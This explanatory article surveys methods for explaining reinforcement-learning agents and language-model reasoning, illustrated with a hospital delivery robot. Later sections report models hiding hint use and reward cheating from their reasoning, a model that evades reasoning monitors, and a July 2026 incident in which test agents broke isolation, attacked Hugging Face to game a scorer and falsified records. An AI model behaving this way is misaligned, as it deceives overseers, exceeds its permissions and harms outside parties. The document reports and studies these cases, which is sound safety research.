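Unlike clips of separate moments, a policy graph shows how situations lead to one another. Each node is a group of similar states, labelled with the agent's usual action, and arrows show the transitions between groups. The number on each arrow is the share of visits to the first group that lead to the second. In the delivery robot's graph, one group might be "person present", labelled "long corridor", and another "corridor empty", labelled "short corridor".

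The choice of groups determines what people can learn from the graph. Grouping the robot's states by battery level would put both actions in each group, so the graph would not explain the choice of corridor. Grouping them by whether a person is present shows which corridor the robot chooses in each group, but not its battery level.

This can make the arrows misleading. Suppose someone is in the corridor all day, the robot's battery is low after one detour, and the robot always recharges after the second. Half of its detours lead to another detour and half to the charger, so both arrows from "person present" are labeled 50%. Someone who follows them would expect the robot to make three or more detours between charges one time in four, but it never does. The arrows are correct as averages, but the graph leaves out the information that determines what the robot does next.

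Related methods produce other kinds of diagram. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) describes work that converts policies with memory into finite-state automata, diagrams of a fixed set of internal states and the transitions between them. Saulières describes summaries made of landmarks, which are milestones the agent tries to reach. The landmarks form a partial order, so some must come before others while the rest can come at any time. For example, the delivery robot must collect a parcel before delivering it but could recharge before or after collecting it. Such a diagram gives a good overview of a long task but shows little of how the agent gets from one landmark to the next.

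### Tracing behaviour to training data

The methods above describe what an agent does. Trajectory attribution looks for the past experience that made it behave that way. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards. In a method published by Deshmukh and colleagues in 2023, the agent learns from a fixed set of trajectories, so researchers can remove some of them and train again. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, describe the procedure and tried to reproduce its results:

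1. Use a neural network to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers, and group similar trajectories into clusters.
2. For each cluster, train a new policy on all the data except that cluster.
3. Give the new policies the state in question and see which of them choose a different action from the original.
4. Attribute the decision to a cluster whose removal changes the action. If there are several, favour one whose removal changes the data as a whole very little.

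In a small grid world, the original agent's expected return from the starting state was 0.307. Policies trained without one of the ten clusters of trajectories had expected returns between 0.287 and 0.305. The cluster whose removal caused the largest drop also accounted for half of the attributed decisions. The policy trained on all the data also had the highest expected return in the games Seaquest and Breakout, but not in Q\*bert. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could not confirm that people can identify the trajectories behind a decision, because the original experiments with people were too limited.

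A long trajectory may contain several kinds of behaviour, so attributing a decision to the whole trajectory can be too vague. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) divide trajectories into shorter segments and group these into recurring behaviours. They then train a model to imitate each behaviour and use these models to identify which behaviour an action belongs to.

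*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents with more than one objective. A user sets the weight of each objective, such as speed and saving energy. TREX records the trained agent under those weights, cuts the recordings into segments of 20 steps and groups the segments. It then trains one copy of the agent on all the segments, and further copies that each leave out one group. If leaving out a group raises the return for one objective and lowers it for another, the behaviour in that group probably affects the balance between the objectives.

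In one test, a simulated running robot weighted speed and energy saving equally. Removing one group of segments raised the copy's return for speed by 34% and lowered its return for energy saving by 15%. This fits the videos of that group, which showed small, slow hops. Removing a group with longer strides had the opposite effect.

TREX explains which experiences a copy needs to be trained on to strike the same balance as the agent. It does not identify the experiences that originally taught the agent to hop, because it uses recordings of the finished agent. The copy may also differ from the agent. For a simulated swimming robot that gave most weight to saving energy, the agent's return for speed was 51.3 and the full copy's was 69.8. This difference of 18.5 is almost as large as the biggest effect of removing any group, 19.5. The tables also don't show how much the results would vary if the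 researchers retrained the copies. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the copies, and add that the method requires a lot of computation because every group needs another round of training.

Removing data is harder to interpret when an agent learns by acting, because each change to the policy also changes the data it collects next. Rachum and colleagues describe a method for this case that Hu and colleagues published in 2025. It estimates whether each record in the current round of training pushed the policy towards or away from a particular action. It doesn't follow the effects into later rounds, so it cannot show what policy the agent would have learned without that record.

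### From an unwanted behaviour to its causes

An owner may want to know why an agent has a particular bad habit. Rachum and colleagues' measure m gives each policy a number for how strongly it shows a behaviour, which makes it possible to state this question precisely. They demonstrated it with a simulated car on a four-lane highway. The car received rewards for speed and for keeping to the right, and penalties for collisions. It first learned to avoid most crashes by driving slowly in the right-hand lane. Later it sped up and crashed more often.

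To measure this habit, the researchers chose six situations in which the car had turned left, turned right or accelerated and then crashed two steps later. Their measure is the average probability that a policy takes the action that led to the crash. Tracking it throughout training shows when the habit became stronger or weaker. They attribute the later crashes to the reward for extra speed outweighing the additional collision penalties. They reached this explanation by comparing the parts of the reward, without an automatic method to explain the measure.

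Rachum and colleagues propose three ways to build such a method. It could trace changes in m to individual training records, use Shapley values to find which inputs contribute to m, or search for the smallest change to the policy that would reduce m. This search might show, for example, that the car needs to slow down more often when another vehicle is close ahead. They did not implement any of the three, so nobody yet knows how well the approaches would explain a habit like this one.

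The results would also depend on which situations the measure covers. If a measure of overtaking checks only whether the car changes lane 20 metres behind another vehicle, it will miss a policy that changes lane at 10 metres. Some of the chosen situations may also never arise when the policy drives, and its actions in them could be arbitrary. The measure would then record a habit that the car never shows on the road.

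## Explanations in words and agents' accounts of themselves

People need some practice to read saliency maps, bar charts and trees, so researchers have also tried to explain agents in ordinary sentences. Language models have made such sentences easy to produce, but readers can't tell from a fluent sentence where its content came from.

Suppose the delivery robot's battery is full, a person is in the short corridor, and the robot takes the long one. Its owner then reads this explanation: "I went the long way because someone was in the short corridor and my battery was full enough for the detour." The first reason is true, but the second is false. The owner can discover this by querying the policy with a person present and the battery low, because it still chooses the long corridor.

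That check works whatever the origin of the sentence, but the likely source of the error differs.

| Writer of the sentence | Where the content comes from | How the false reason could get in |
|---|---|---|
| A second model trained on people's comments | What people say when they see such behaviour | The commentators assumed that a sensible robot considers its battery |
| A language model that receives measurements of the robot | The measurements, plus anything the language model adds | The battery level was among the measurements, and the language model turned it into a reason |
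| The robot itself, if a language model controls it | The robot's earlier text and its training | The reason sounds responsible, whether or not it affected the choice |

### Rationales learned from people

Ehsan and colleagues (2018, 2019) trained a model on examples of an agent's actions paired with people's written explanations of them. For a new action, the model writes a rationale, roughly what a person would say in the agent's place. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, object that such a model learns how people perceive the agent. Its training never compares the rationales with what happens inside the agent's network, so it would give the same rationale for two robots that act alike for different reasons.

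A rationale can still be correct if the commentators understood the agent. It is least reliable when the agent works in a way people don't expect, which is when a developer most needs an explanation. One of the ten practitioners Wu and colleagues interviewed described a self-driving car that keeps its speed while a pedestrian crosses the road. The person in the car needs to know whether the car has calculated that it cannot hit the pedestrian or has ignored them. Most commentators would probably assume the car had seen the pedestrian, and a model trained on their comments would learn to write that. A developer could tell the two cases apart by moving the pedestrian into the car's path in a simulator and checking whether the car brakes.

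Wu and colleagues built LangXRL, a system that bases its explanations on tests of this kind. It removes an object from what the agent observed, records how the decision changes, and describes the resulting graph of influences in words. Users can also edit the observations and see how the agent responds. In a small study with seven developers and seven users of their agents, the developers found 20.9% more faults and limitations with LangXRL than with a baseline method.

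### Summaries written by a language model

LangXRL, described in Towers (2025), *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, puts measured facts into words. It uses a language model to summarise the step-by-step predictions from temporal reward decomposition for people without technical knowledge.

Towers compared three prompts: one with no information about the game, one that described the game, and one that described both the game and the current situation. The extra context should make the summary more informative, but it also adds content that doesn't come from the agent. The agent predicts only amounts of reward. If the summary of a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent mentions a ghost the agent expects to eat, the language model has inferred the ghost from the size of the predicted reward and information about the game.

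In a survey, people identified agents' goals significantly better with Towers' explanations of the future, which included these summaries, than with two baseline methods. This result is some evidence that the explanations contain true information, but it does not show that every sentence in a summary is correct.

A summary can also misstate what a correct number means. The delivery robot's expected collision penalty in the short corridor is 6, and a language model might write that a collision there was likely. But 6 could mean a 60% chance of a penalty of 10 or a 6% chance of a penalty of 100. The owner can catch this error by looking up the penalty's size in the reward function.

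### Reasoning before an action and reports after it

Some agents are language models. Their state is the text they have received and written so far, and their action may be an answer or a command to a computer. Developers use reinforcement learning to train many of them to write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act.

Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so its written reasoning can influence an action only if it comes before that action. If the owner asks a robot of this kind an hour later why it took the long corridor, the robot writes a likely explanation from the record of its trip, much as it might from another robot's record. The explanation may be correct, but it needs the same checks as a rationale.

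Reasoning written before an action does not necessarily determine the action either. Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that the effect varied substantially between tasks.

An agent's reasoning at one step may also be a poor guide to its next step. *TALES* (2025) describes preliminary tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned before every move in text adventure games. Its reasoning at one step sometimes contradicted its reasoning at later steps.

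### Does the reasoning mention what influenced the answer?

Researchers usually test this by planting an influence, just as Greydanus and colleagues planted hint pixels in Atari games:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

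Chen and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic used this design in 2025. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints in the form of added text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and an AI judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong relationship to model size. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the judge counted more statements as acknowledgements, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

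The result depends heavily on the judging method. The AI judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Young also used a second procedure, which accepted any case containing certain telltale phrases and passed the rest to a panel of three other AI judges. This procedure gave an overall rate of 82.6% and ranked the hints differently.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
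|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion ranks second to last by one measure and first by the other. A model can mention the professor and then argue as though it had reached the answer independently, and a phrase search counts that as an acknowledgement. Young compared the two procedures with each other but did not check either against human judgements.

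Users often read only the final answer, which is even less informative than the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases from the same experiment. Both contained such words in 32.4% of cases, only the reasoning did in 55.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 93.0% of cases but in none of its 819 answers.

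These figures are approximate. The search words include "source" and "evaluation", which can appear for other reasons, and the reasoning is usually much longer than the answer, so it has more chances to contain them. Still, the gap is large enough that anyone who wants to know what influenced a model should read the reasoning if it is available.

### Is an omission a falsehood?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete without being false. The researchers sampled 128 responses to each question from three models and calculated how often at least one response in a group of a given size would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model's rate rose to almost 90% for groups of 16. The other two models' rates rose less and stayed below 50%. For two other kinds of hint, larger groups made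 little difference.

Larger groups can only raise this figure, so the difference between hints is more informative. It suggests that models often leave out the professor by chance but leave out the other hints for a more systematic reason. This is little help to someone investigating a single decision, who has only the reasoning that came before it and will still be misled if that reasoning omits the decisive influence.

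Researchers also disagree about how training affects what models leave out of their stated reasoning. Many reasoning models are trained with rewards that depend only on the final answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models acknowledge influences such as a professor's opinion more often than ordinary language models do. One hypothesis in the paper is that rewards for correct answers encourage a model to discuss the opinion openly, because this helps determine how much weight it deserves. Young points out that the same kind of reward does not directly encourage the reasoning to stay readable or accurate.

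Chen and colleagues' results partly support both positions. More training of this kind improved faithfulness modestly, but the gains levelled off. When models learned to exploit hints to earn reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Rewarding correct answers may therefore encourage open reasoning on ordinary questions without making a model disclose that it is cheating.

### OpenAI's statement about GPT-6 Astra

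AI developers also use models' written reasoning to monitor them. Monitorability is how well a person or program can detect what a model is doing, in this case by reading its reasoning. It is a less demanding standard than faithfulness, because reasoning can reveal a harmful plan without reflecting everything that led to it.

In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported on 3 September that its new model GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over the content of its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI called the decrease "substantial" in the model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

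OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it instructed Astra to avoid detection, so they show what the model can do but not how often it does so unprompted. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, and saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text. But finding no sign of a bad motive in Astra's reasoning is weaker evidence that it has none than it would be for Sol. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to examine models beyond reading their reasoning.

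Later models may be even harder to explain in this way. Astra uses a looped Transformer, a network that runs its intermediate results through the same layers several times, so it can do more of its work without producing text. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could not read any of a model's reasoning steps.

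### Explaining what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

An incident at OpenAI shows how investigators use written reasoning to explain real behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

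Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to find out why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, then checked samples.

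To identify motives, an AI agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged every motive it found, so each of the 100 could have several.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that would score the task, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
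| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to work on | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis rated the scoring program as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring program so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they believed the program would check how they had reached their result, but OpenAI had not included such a check. Someone who knew only the agents' actions and the real scoring rules would have struggled to explain their interest in the program, but the agents' reasoning revealed the mistaken belief.

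The reasoning also showed that agents often knew the attack was outside their task. One agent noted this, added that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and decided to continue.

METR calls its answers preliminary but is fairly confident that it had the relevant records. It traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of some actions, but the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. METR saw no sign that the agents were interested in manipulating their written reasoning, which makes that reasoning better evidence of their motives.

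The tags are less certain because METR had no time to check them in detail. They are a language model's summary of what other language models wrote, so either stage could introduce errors. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It once described an agent's deceptive act without making clear that the act was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

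Telling new copies of the agents how the scoring program really worked would have tested the main conclusion. If the copies had then lost interest in Hugging Face, the explanation would have been much better supported. But about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, and METR could not query it.

The investigation also did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. The agents' reasoning could not settle this, because it records what they considered during the incident, not how they came to reason that way.

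## Who the explanation is for

METR's investigators wanted to know why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. An engineer training the next agents would also need to know which part of the training to change, while a customer of Hugging Face might only want to know whether the agents had reached the customer's files. An accurate account that satisfies one of these people can be useless to the others, so whether an explanation is adequate depends on who wants it and why. Heuillet and colleagues give the example of a saliency map, which can show what a network recognised as a dog but tells someone concerned about privacy very little.

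### The audiences and their questions

Heuillet and colleagues adapted a table of five audiences from work by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. Domain experts, such as doctors who use a model, want to know whether to trust it and may hope to learn more about their field. People affected by its decisions want to understand their situation and check that the decision was fair. Developers want to improve the product. Executives want to understand their company's systems and know whether they comply with the law. Regulators want to certify or audit those systems.

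The table also lists abstract goals for each audience, but these barely distinguish the audiences. For instance, "informativeness" is a goal for all five. The table leaves out what each audience asks, what it already knows and how much time it has. It also groups experts who study an agent's decisions with operators, who supervise the agent and can overrule it. The next table gives each audience's questions and assumed knowledge for the delivery robot, which carries medicines around a hospital.

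| Audience | Question | Knowledge to assume | Explanation that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why did it take the long corridor when nobody was there? | The network, the reward and the training method | A poster of a person lowers the short corridor's collision value to −6, and covering the poster restores it to 0 |
| Domain expert (head of logistics) | Are the detours worth it? | Deliveries and the building, but not machine learning | On a full battery, avoiding a person costs 1 point on delivery and 1 on energy, and saves 5 on collisions |
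| Operator | Do I need to step in? | What the robot usually does | It goes the long way when someone is present, but the choice is close on a low battery |
| Affected person (a patient whose medicine came late) | Why did I have to wait? | Nothing about the robot | Someone was in the short corridor. If it had been empty, the robot would have come that way |
| Executive | Can we use it in our other hospitals? | Costs and legal duties | It met people on 40 of 1,000 trips and took the long corridor every time, but nobody has tested it in a building with only one corridor |
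| Regulator | Does it follow the safety rule, and how can I check? | The rule and how to run an audit | Test results for all four states, with the means to repeat the tests |

Developers need an explanation that points to something they can change. Wu and colleagues interviewed one whose self-driving car often collided with other cars in roundabouts. The explanations suggested that the car treated a roundabout as an intersection and could not find the traffic lights, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts. Another developer saw from a saliency map that a game-playing agent was focusing on useless background, suspected a misleading reward, and changed the algorithm.

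The head of logistics needs reasons they can disagree with, because they may know that some medicines are urgent and that the penalty for a late delivery should be more than 1 point. The operator needs an answer that affects what they do next, such as charging the robot before visiting hours. The patient needs an answer about this delivery that they can dispute. If a camera shows that the short corridor was empty, they have grounds for a complaint. The executive needs evidence from many trips and a warning about where that evidence stops applying. A regulator needs a way to check any explanation, because they cannot simply take the company's word.

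The same person can belong to several audiences. A nurse may be waiting for a delivery and also have the authority to stop the robot.

Researchers have served some of these groups more than others. Heuillet and colleagues name the target audiences for 15 methods. They list experts for 14, affected people for 5, developers for 3, executives for 2 and regulators for none. These are the reviewers' own judgements, and some look optimistic. For example, they consider Greydanus and colleagues' saliency maps suitable for affected people, but one of Wu and colleagues' interviewees had to explain how such maps work every time they showed one to end users.

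### Which causes people want to hear

Much of the theory behind these differences comes from research on how people explain things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller reviewed more than 250 papers on this subject from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. His main finding is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that they explain why one thing happened rather than another, called the foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adds that people ask contrastive questions when an event surprises them, so the foil is usually what they expected to happen.

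A contrastive question, which asks why one thing happened rather than another, is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), the explainer only has to understand the difference between the two cases, so an answer can be complete even if nobody knows every cause of the event.

Miller also found that people rarely expect a full list of causes and instead select a few, in ways that reflect their own biases. Neither a high probability nor a statistical pattern without an underlying cause is enough to make an explanation satisfying. For example, the patient would learn little from hearing that the robot takes the long corridor on 4% of its trips.

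Many automatic methods choose the foil themselves, for example by taking the nearest decision-tree branch that ends in a different answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that the foil should instead represent the listener's own reasoning, so that the explanation addresses a gap in that reasoning. The paper distinguishes contrastive explanations, which compare two outcomes, from counterfactual ones, which identify a small change in the input that would alter the outcome. These are hard to tell apart when only two outcomes are possible. If the hospital had a third corridor, however, "why the long one rather than the short one?" would still compare only the long and short corridors, while removing the person might send the robot down the third.

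This research describes the explanations people ask for and give each other. It does not show that a short contrastive answer gives people an accurate picture of a trained agent, and Narayanan and colleagues found that complete explanations often worked better.

### Explaining the difference between two models

If people ask because they expected something else, an explanation should correct whatever led them to expect it. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a method for programs that plan a series of actions. Earlier planning programs explained a plan using their own model of the task. The researchers call this a "soliloquy" because it ignores what the listener believes. A 2018 follow-up study with the same main title notes that soliloquies were more useful to experts looking for errors than to people in everyday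 situations.

The method compares two models of the task, each with its own facts, possible actions and costs. R is the agent's model, and H is what the listener believes that model to be. The agent's plan is the best one under R but not under H, which is why it surprises the listener. The explanation is a set of corrections E, taken from R:

Choose the smallest E such that the agent's plan is the best one under H + E

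*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) treats every other plan in the listener's model as a possible foil, so the listener doesn't have to name one.

Suppose the delivery robot takes the long corridor when its battery is full and a person is present. The returns are 3 for the short corridor and 6 for the long one. A nurse and a porter both expected the robot to take the short corridor, but for different reasons.

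| Listener | Mistaken belief | Returns the listener expects | Sentence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | The short corridor is empty | Short 9, long 7 | "Someone is in the short corridor." |
| Porter | The expected collision penalty there is 2, not 6 | Short 7, long 6 | "A collision there is three times as likely as you think." |

Each sentence brings its listener's figures to 3 and 6, which makes the long corridor the obvious choice. Swapping the sentences would puzzle both listeners, because the porter can already see the person and the nurse has no reason to worry about collisions in a corridor she believes is empty.

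Sometimes more than one correction would work. Suppose a technician believes that the short corridor's collision penalty is 4 instead of 6, and that the long corridor's energy penalty is 4 instead of 2. The technician therefore expects returns of 5 for the short corridor and 4 for the long one. Correcting only the collision penalty changes these to 3 and 4, and correcting only the energy penalty changes them to 5 and 6. Either correction makes the long corridor the better choice, and the formula does not rank one correction above the other. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites research in which users valued such theoretically equivalent corrections differently. The choice of correction can also matter for safety, because a technician who hears only about energy will no longer be surprised that the long corridor is better but will still underestimate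 the risk of a collision.

Model reconciliation also requires someone to know what the listener believes. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) avoids this by turning the user's question into a constraint. If the porter asks why the robot didn't take the short corridor, the program replans with the short corridor required and reports that the return falls from 6 to 3.

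A trained neural policy raises a further problem because it has no written model to compare with the listener's. Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*, propose building an approximate model in the user's vocabulary. The user labels examples of a concept, such as screens in which a game character is next to a skull, and a classifier learns to recognise it. The program then tests the agent's model or a simulator to find rules that use these concepts. If it cannot find an explanation, it prompts the user for more concepts.

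Sreedharan and Kambhampati distinguish between explaining why a decision is better than an alternative and explaining how the agent reached it. Their approach is best suited to the first, which can be a serious limitation when the agent is wrong. If the robot takes a detour to avoid a poster of a person, the detour is not the better choice, and it would be false to tell the nurse that someone is in the corridor. She needs to know that the robot reacts to the poster as if it were a person. This explanation corrects her beliefs about the robot without changing her correct beliefs about the corridor.

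### What practitioners complained about

Wu and colleagues interviewed ten people who frequently used explanation methods in research or in work on recommendation systems, games, wind farms and self-driving cars. They used the methods to find abnormal behaviour, understand an algorithm's limitations, and help end users decide how far to trust an agent. Wu and colleagues grouped the interviewees' complaints into four pitfalls.

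| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Simplism | A simple copy of the agent describes its behaviour without the reasoning | One game agent's explanations often said only that a unit attacked because it saw an enemy |
| Parochialism | The method fails in new situations | A method worked on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* but not in all games |
| Subjectivism | Explanations learned from people's comments do not match the agent | A car supposedly sped up because a light was about to turn green, but its developer suspected that it was just going downhill |
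| Formalism | The explanation is too abstract for its audience | Users who understood saliency maps still could not tell how the highlighted objects affected the decision |

How formal an explanation should be depends on its audience. An engineer may learn from a map that confuses a passenger, but the story about the traffic light would mislead both. One practitioner warned that users who lack the patience or background to follow an explanation tend to believe it and rely on it too much. Developers therefore cannot assume that a confusing explanation will make people cautious.

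Ten half-hour interviews cannot show how common these problems are. And the interviewees were practitioners, so their remarks about end users are second-hand.

### What European law requires

The people affected by an agent's decisions usually have the least access to it, and European law gives them some rights to an explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, including at least those that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

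The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, but an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

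The ruling therefore requires the explanation to be faithful as well as clear. A plausible story about the score would fail because it would not describe the procedure "actually applied", as would a page of formulas because it would not be intelligible. The law firm Arthur Cox adds, in *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision under a 2023 ruling if another company draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

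Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions people make with the help of AI. A person affected by a decision can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include systems used in employment, education and access to essential services.

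It is less clear when this right takes practical effect. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), and the exceptions in *Article 113* do not include Article 86. But an amendment published in July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. The amendment does not mention Article 86, so it is unclear whether people can rely on the right before then. Systems already in use by that date are generally exempt from the Act's high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

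Regulators get stronger powers, since the same amendment lets the EU's AI Office order companies to give it access to the AI systems it supervises and to explain them. The patient whose medicine came late would probably have no claim under either law, because a robot's choice of corridor rarely has a legal or similarly significant effect on anyone.

### Does this make quality subjective?

Heuillet and colleagues write that the quality of an explanation is "always qualitative and subjective", because it depends on the audience, its goal and differences between individuals. If that were right, a company could defend any explanation by finding someone who liked it.

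The quality of an explanation can be tested objectively even though it depends on the audience. For example, anyone can test whether the nurse can predict the robot's route after reading a sentence. The listener's purpose determines which true statements are relevant, but faithfulness does not vary with the listener. "It took the long corridor because its battery was full" is as false for an engineer as for a patient.

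The purpose also determines how much error is acceptable. The rule that the robot always takes the short corridor fails only on the rare trips when people are present. That makes it accurate enough for someone estimating the robot's electricity use, but not for a safety inspector.

Simplification makes it harder to separate relevance from faithfulness. Sreedharan and Kambhampati describe a character in *Montezuma's Revenge* who can safely move past a skull only with a sword. The first screen has no sword, so an explanation for that screen can omit the sword and give a simpler rule, that the character must not be next to the skull. This rule is correct for the first screen but not for the whole game, so it misleads players who don't know that it covers only one screen. Sreedharan and Kambhampati warn that a poor approximation can give users false beliefs, and suggest that the program should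 estimate its uncertainty and report it to the user.

The same can happen with "the robot avoids people". The developer knows that this describes a choice between two corridors, but the patient may conclude that the robot will always keep clear of her. The long corridor also has an expected collision penalty when someone is present. Whether the sentence leads to that belief depends on the reader, so the hospital could ask her what the robot will do if she steps in front of it in the long corridor, then check her answer by running that situation in a simulator.

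## How much time there is to explain and to understand

The hospital can question the patient about the robot at any convenient time, but an operator who sees the robot turn towards an occupied corridor may have only a few seconds to decide whether to stop it. An explanation that arrives after that can't help the operator decide, even if it is accurate and well written.

### Computing, understanding and the deadline

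A computer needs time to produce an explanation, and a person needs time to understand it. There is also a deadline, after which nobody can change the decision. An explanation can affect the decision only if:

time to compute + time to understand + time to respond ≤ time until the deadline

Suppose the delivery robot displays its choice of corridor 5 seconds before it enters. The explanation takes 0.5 seconds to compute and 3 seconds to read, and the operator needs 1 second to press the stop button. That leaves half a second. If the explanation had another sentence that took 2 seconds to read, the operator would press the button too late to keep the robot out of the corridor.

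The deadline for explaining and understanding an agent's action can fall after the agent acts if someone can still stop or undo the action. For example, an operator can stop a robot halfway down a corridor, but a nurse cannot take back a drug once a patient has received it.

Early work dealt mainly with the reader's time. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) contrasts decisions at a patient's bedside or in a running plant, which people must understand quickly, with scientific work, where they may be willing to spend hours. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), by Guidotti and colleagues, lists "time limitation" among the things that determine how interpretable a model is, but notes that none of the work it surveyed had measured how long people need to understand an explanation. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Saeed and Omlin (2021) also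 consider the time it takes to produce an explanation, because some users must react promptly and some computers are slow. Only 2 of the 58 papers they reviewed on the challenges of explaining AI raised the issue of time.

The table compares three people who want to know why the delivery robot drove towards someone. The times are illustrative.

| Person | Time available | What they can use | What still limits them |
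|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Seconds | One sentence or a warning signal | The deadline |
| Developer | Days | Repeated tests with changed inputs | Computing time, because every new version of the robot needs the tests again |
| Accident investigator | Months | Exact calculations, simulations and a second opinion | Missing records, or a model that no longer runs |

Investigators do not always have months, and METR's team had only six days at OpenAI.

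### Before or after the action

If people get an explanation before an agent acts, they can still change the action, but the explanation has to be based on predictions. An explanation given afterwards can also use what happened, but it can only help people prevent a repeat or settle who was responsible.

*Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar-sounding distinction, but about the content of an explanation. A "reactive" explanation covers only the immediate moment, while a "proactive" one covers longer-term consequences. Its example is a car that stops. The reactive explanation is that a pedestrian appeared in front of the car. The proactive one is that the car would otherwise have hit the pedestrian, who might have died. People can give either explanation before or after the car stops.

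The reactive explanation is quicker to read because it leaves the reader to work out the rest from experience. Krajna and colleagues accept this in familiar situations but argue that it is too demanding in unfamiliar ones. A new operator may therefore save reading time with the shorter explanation but miss something an experienced operator would fill in.

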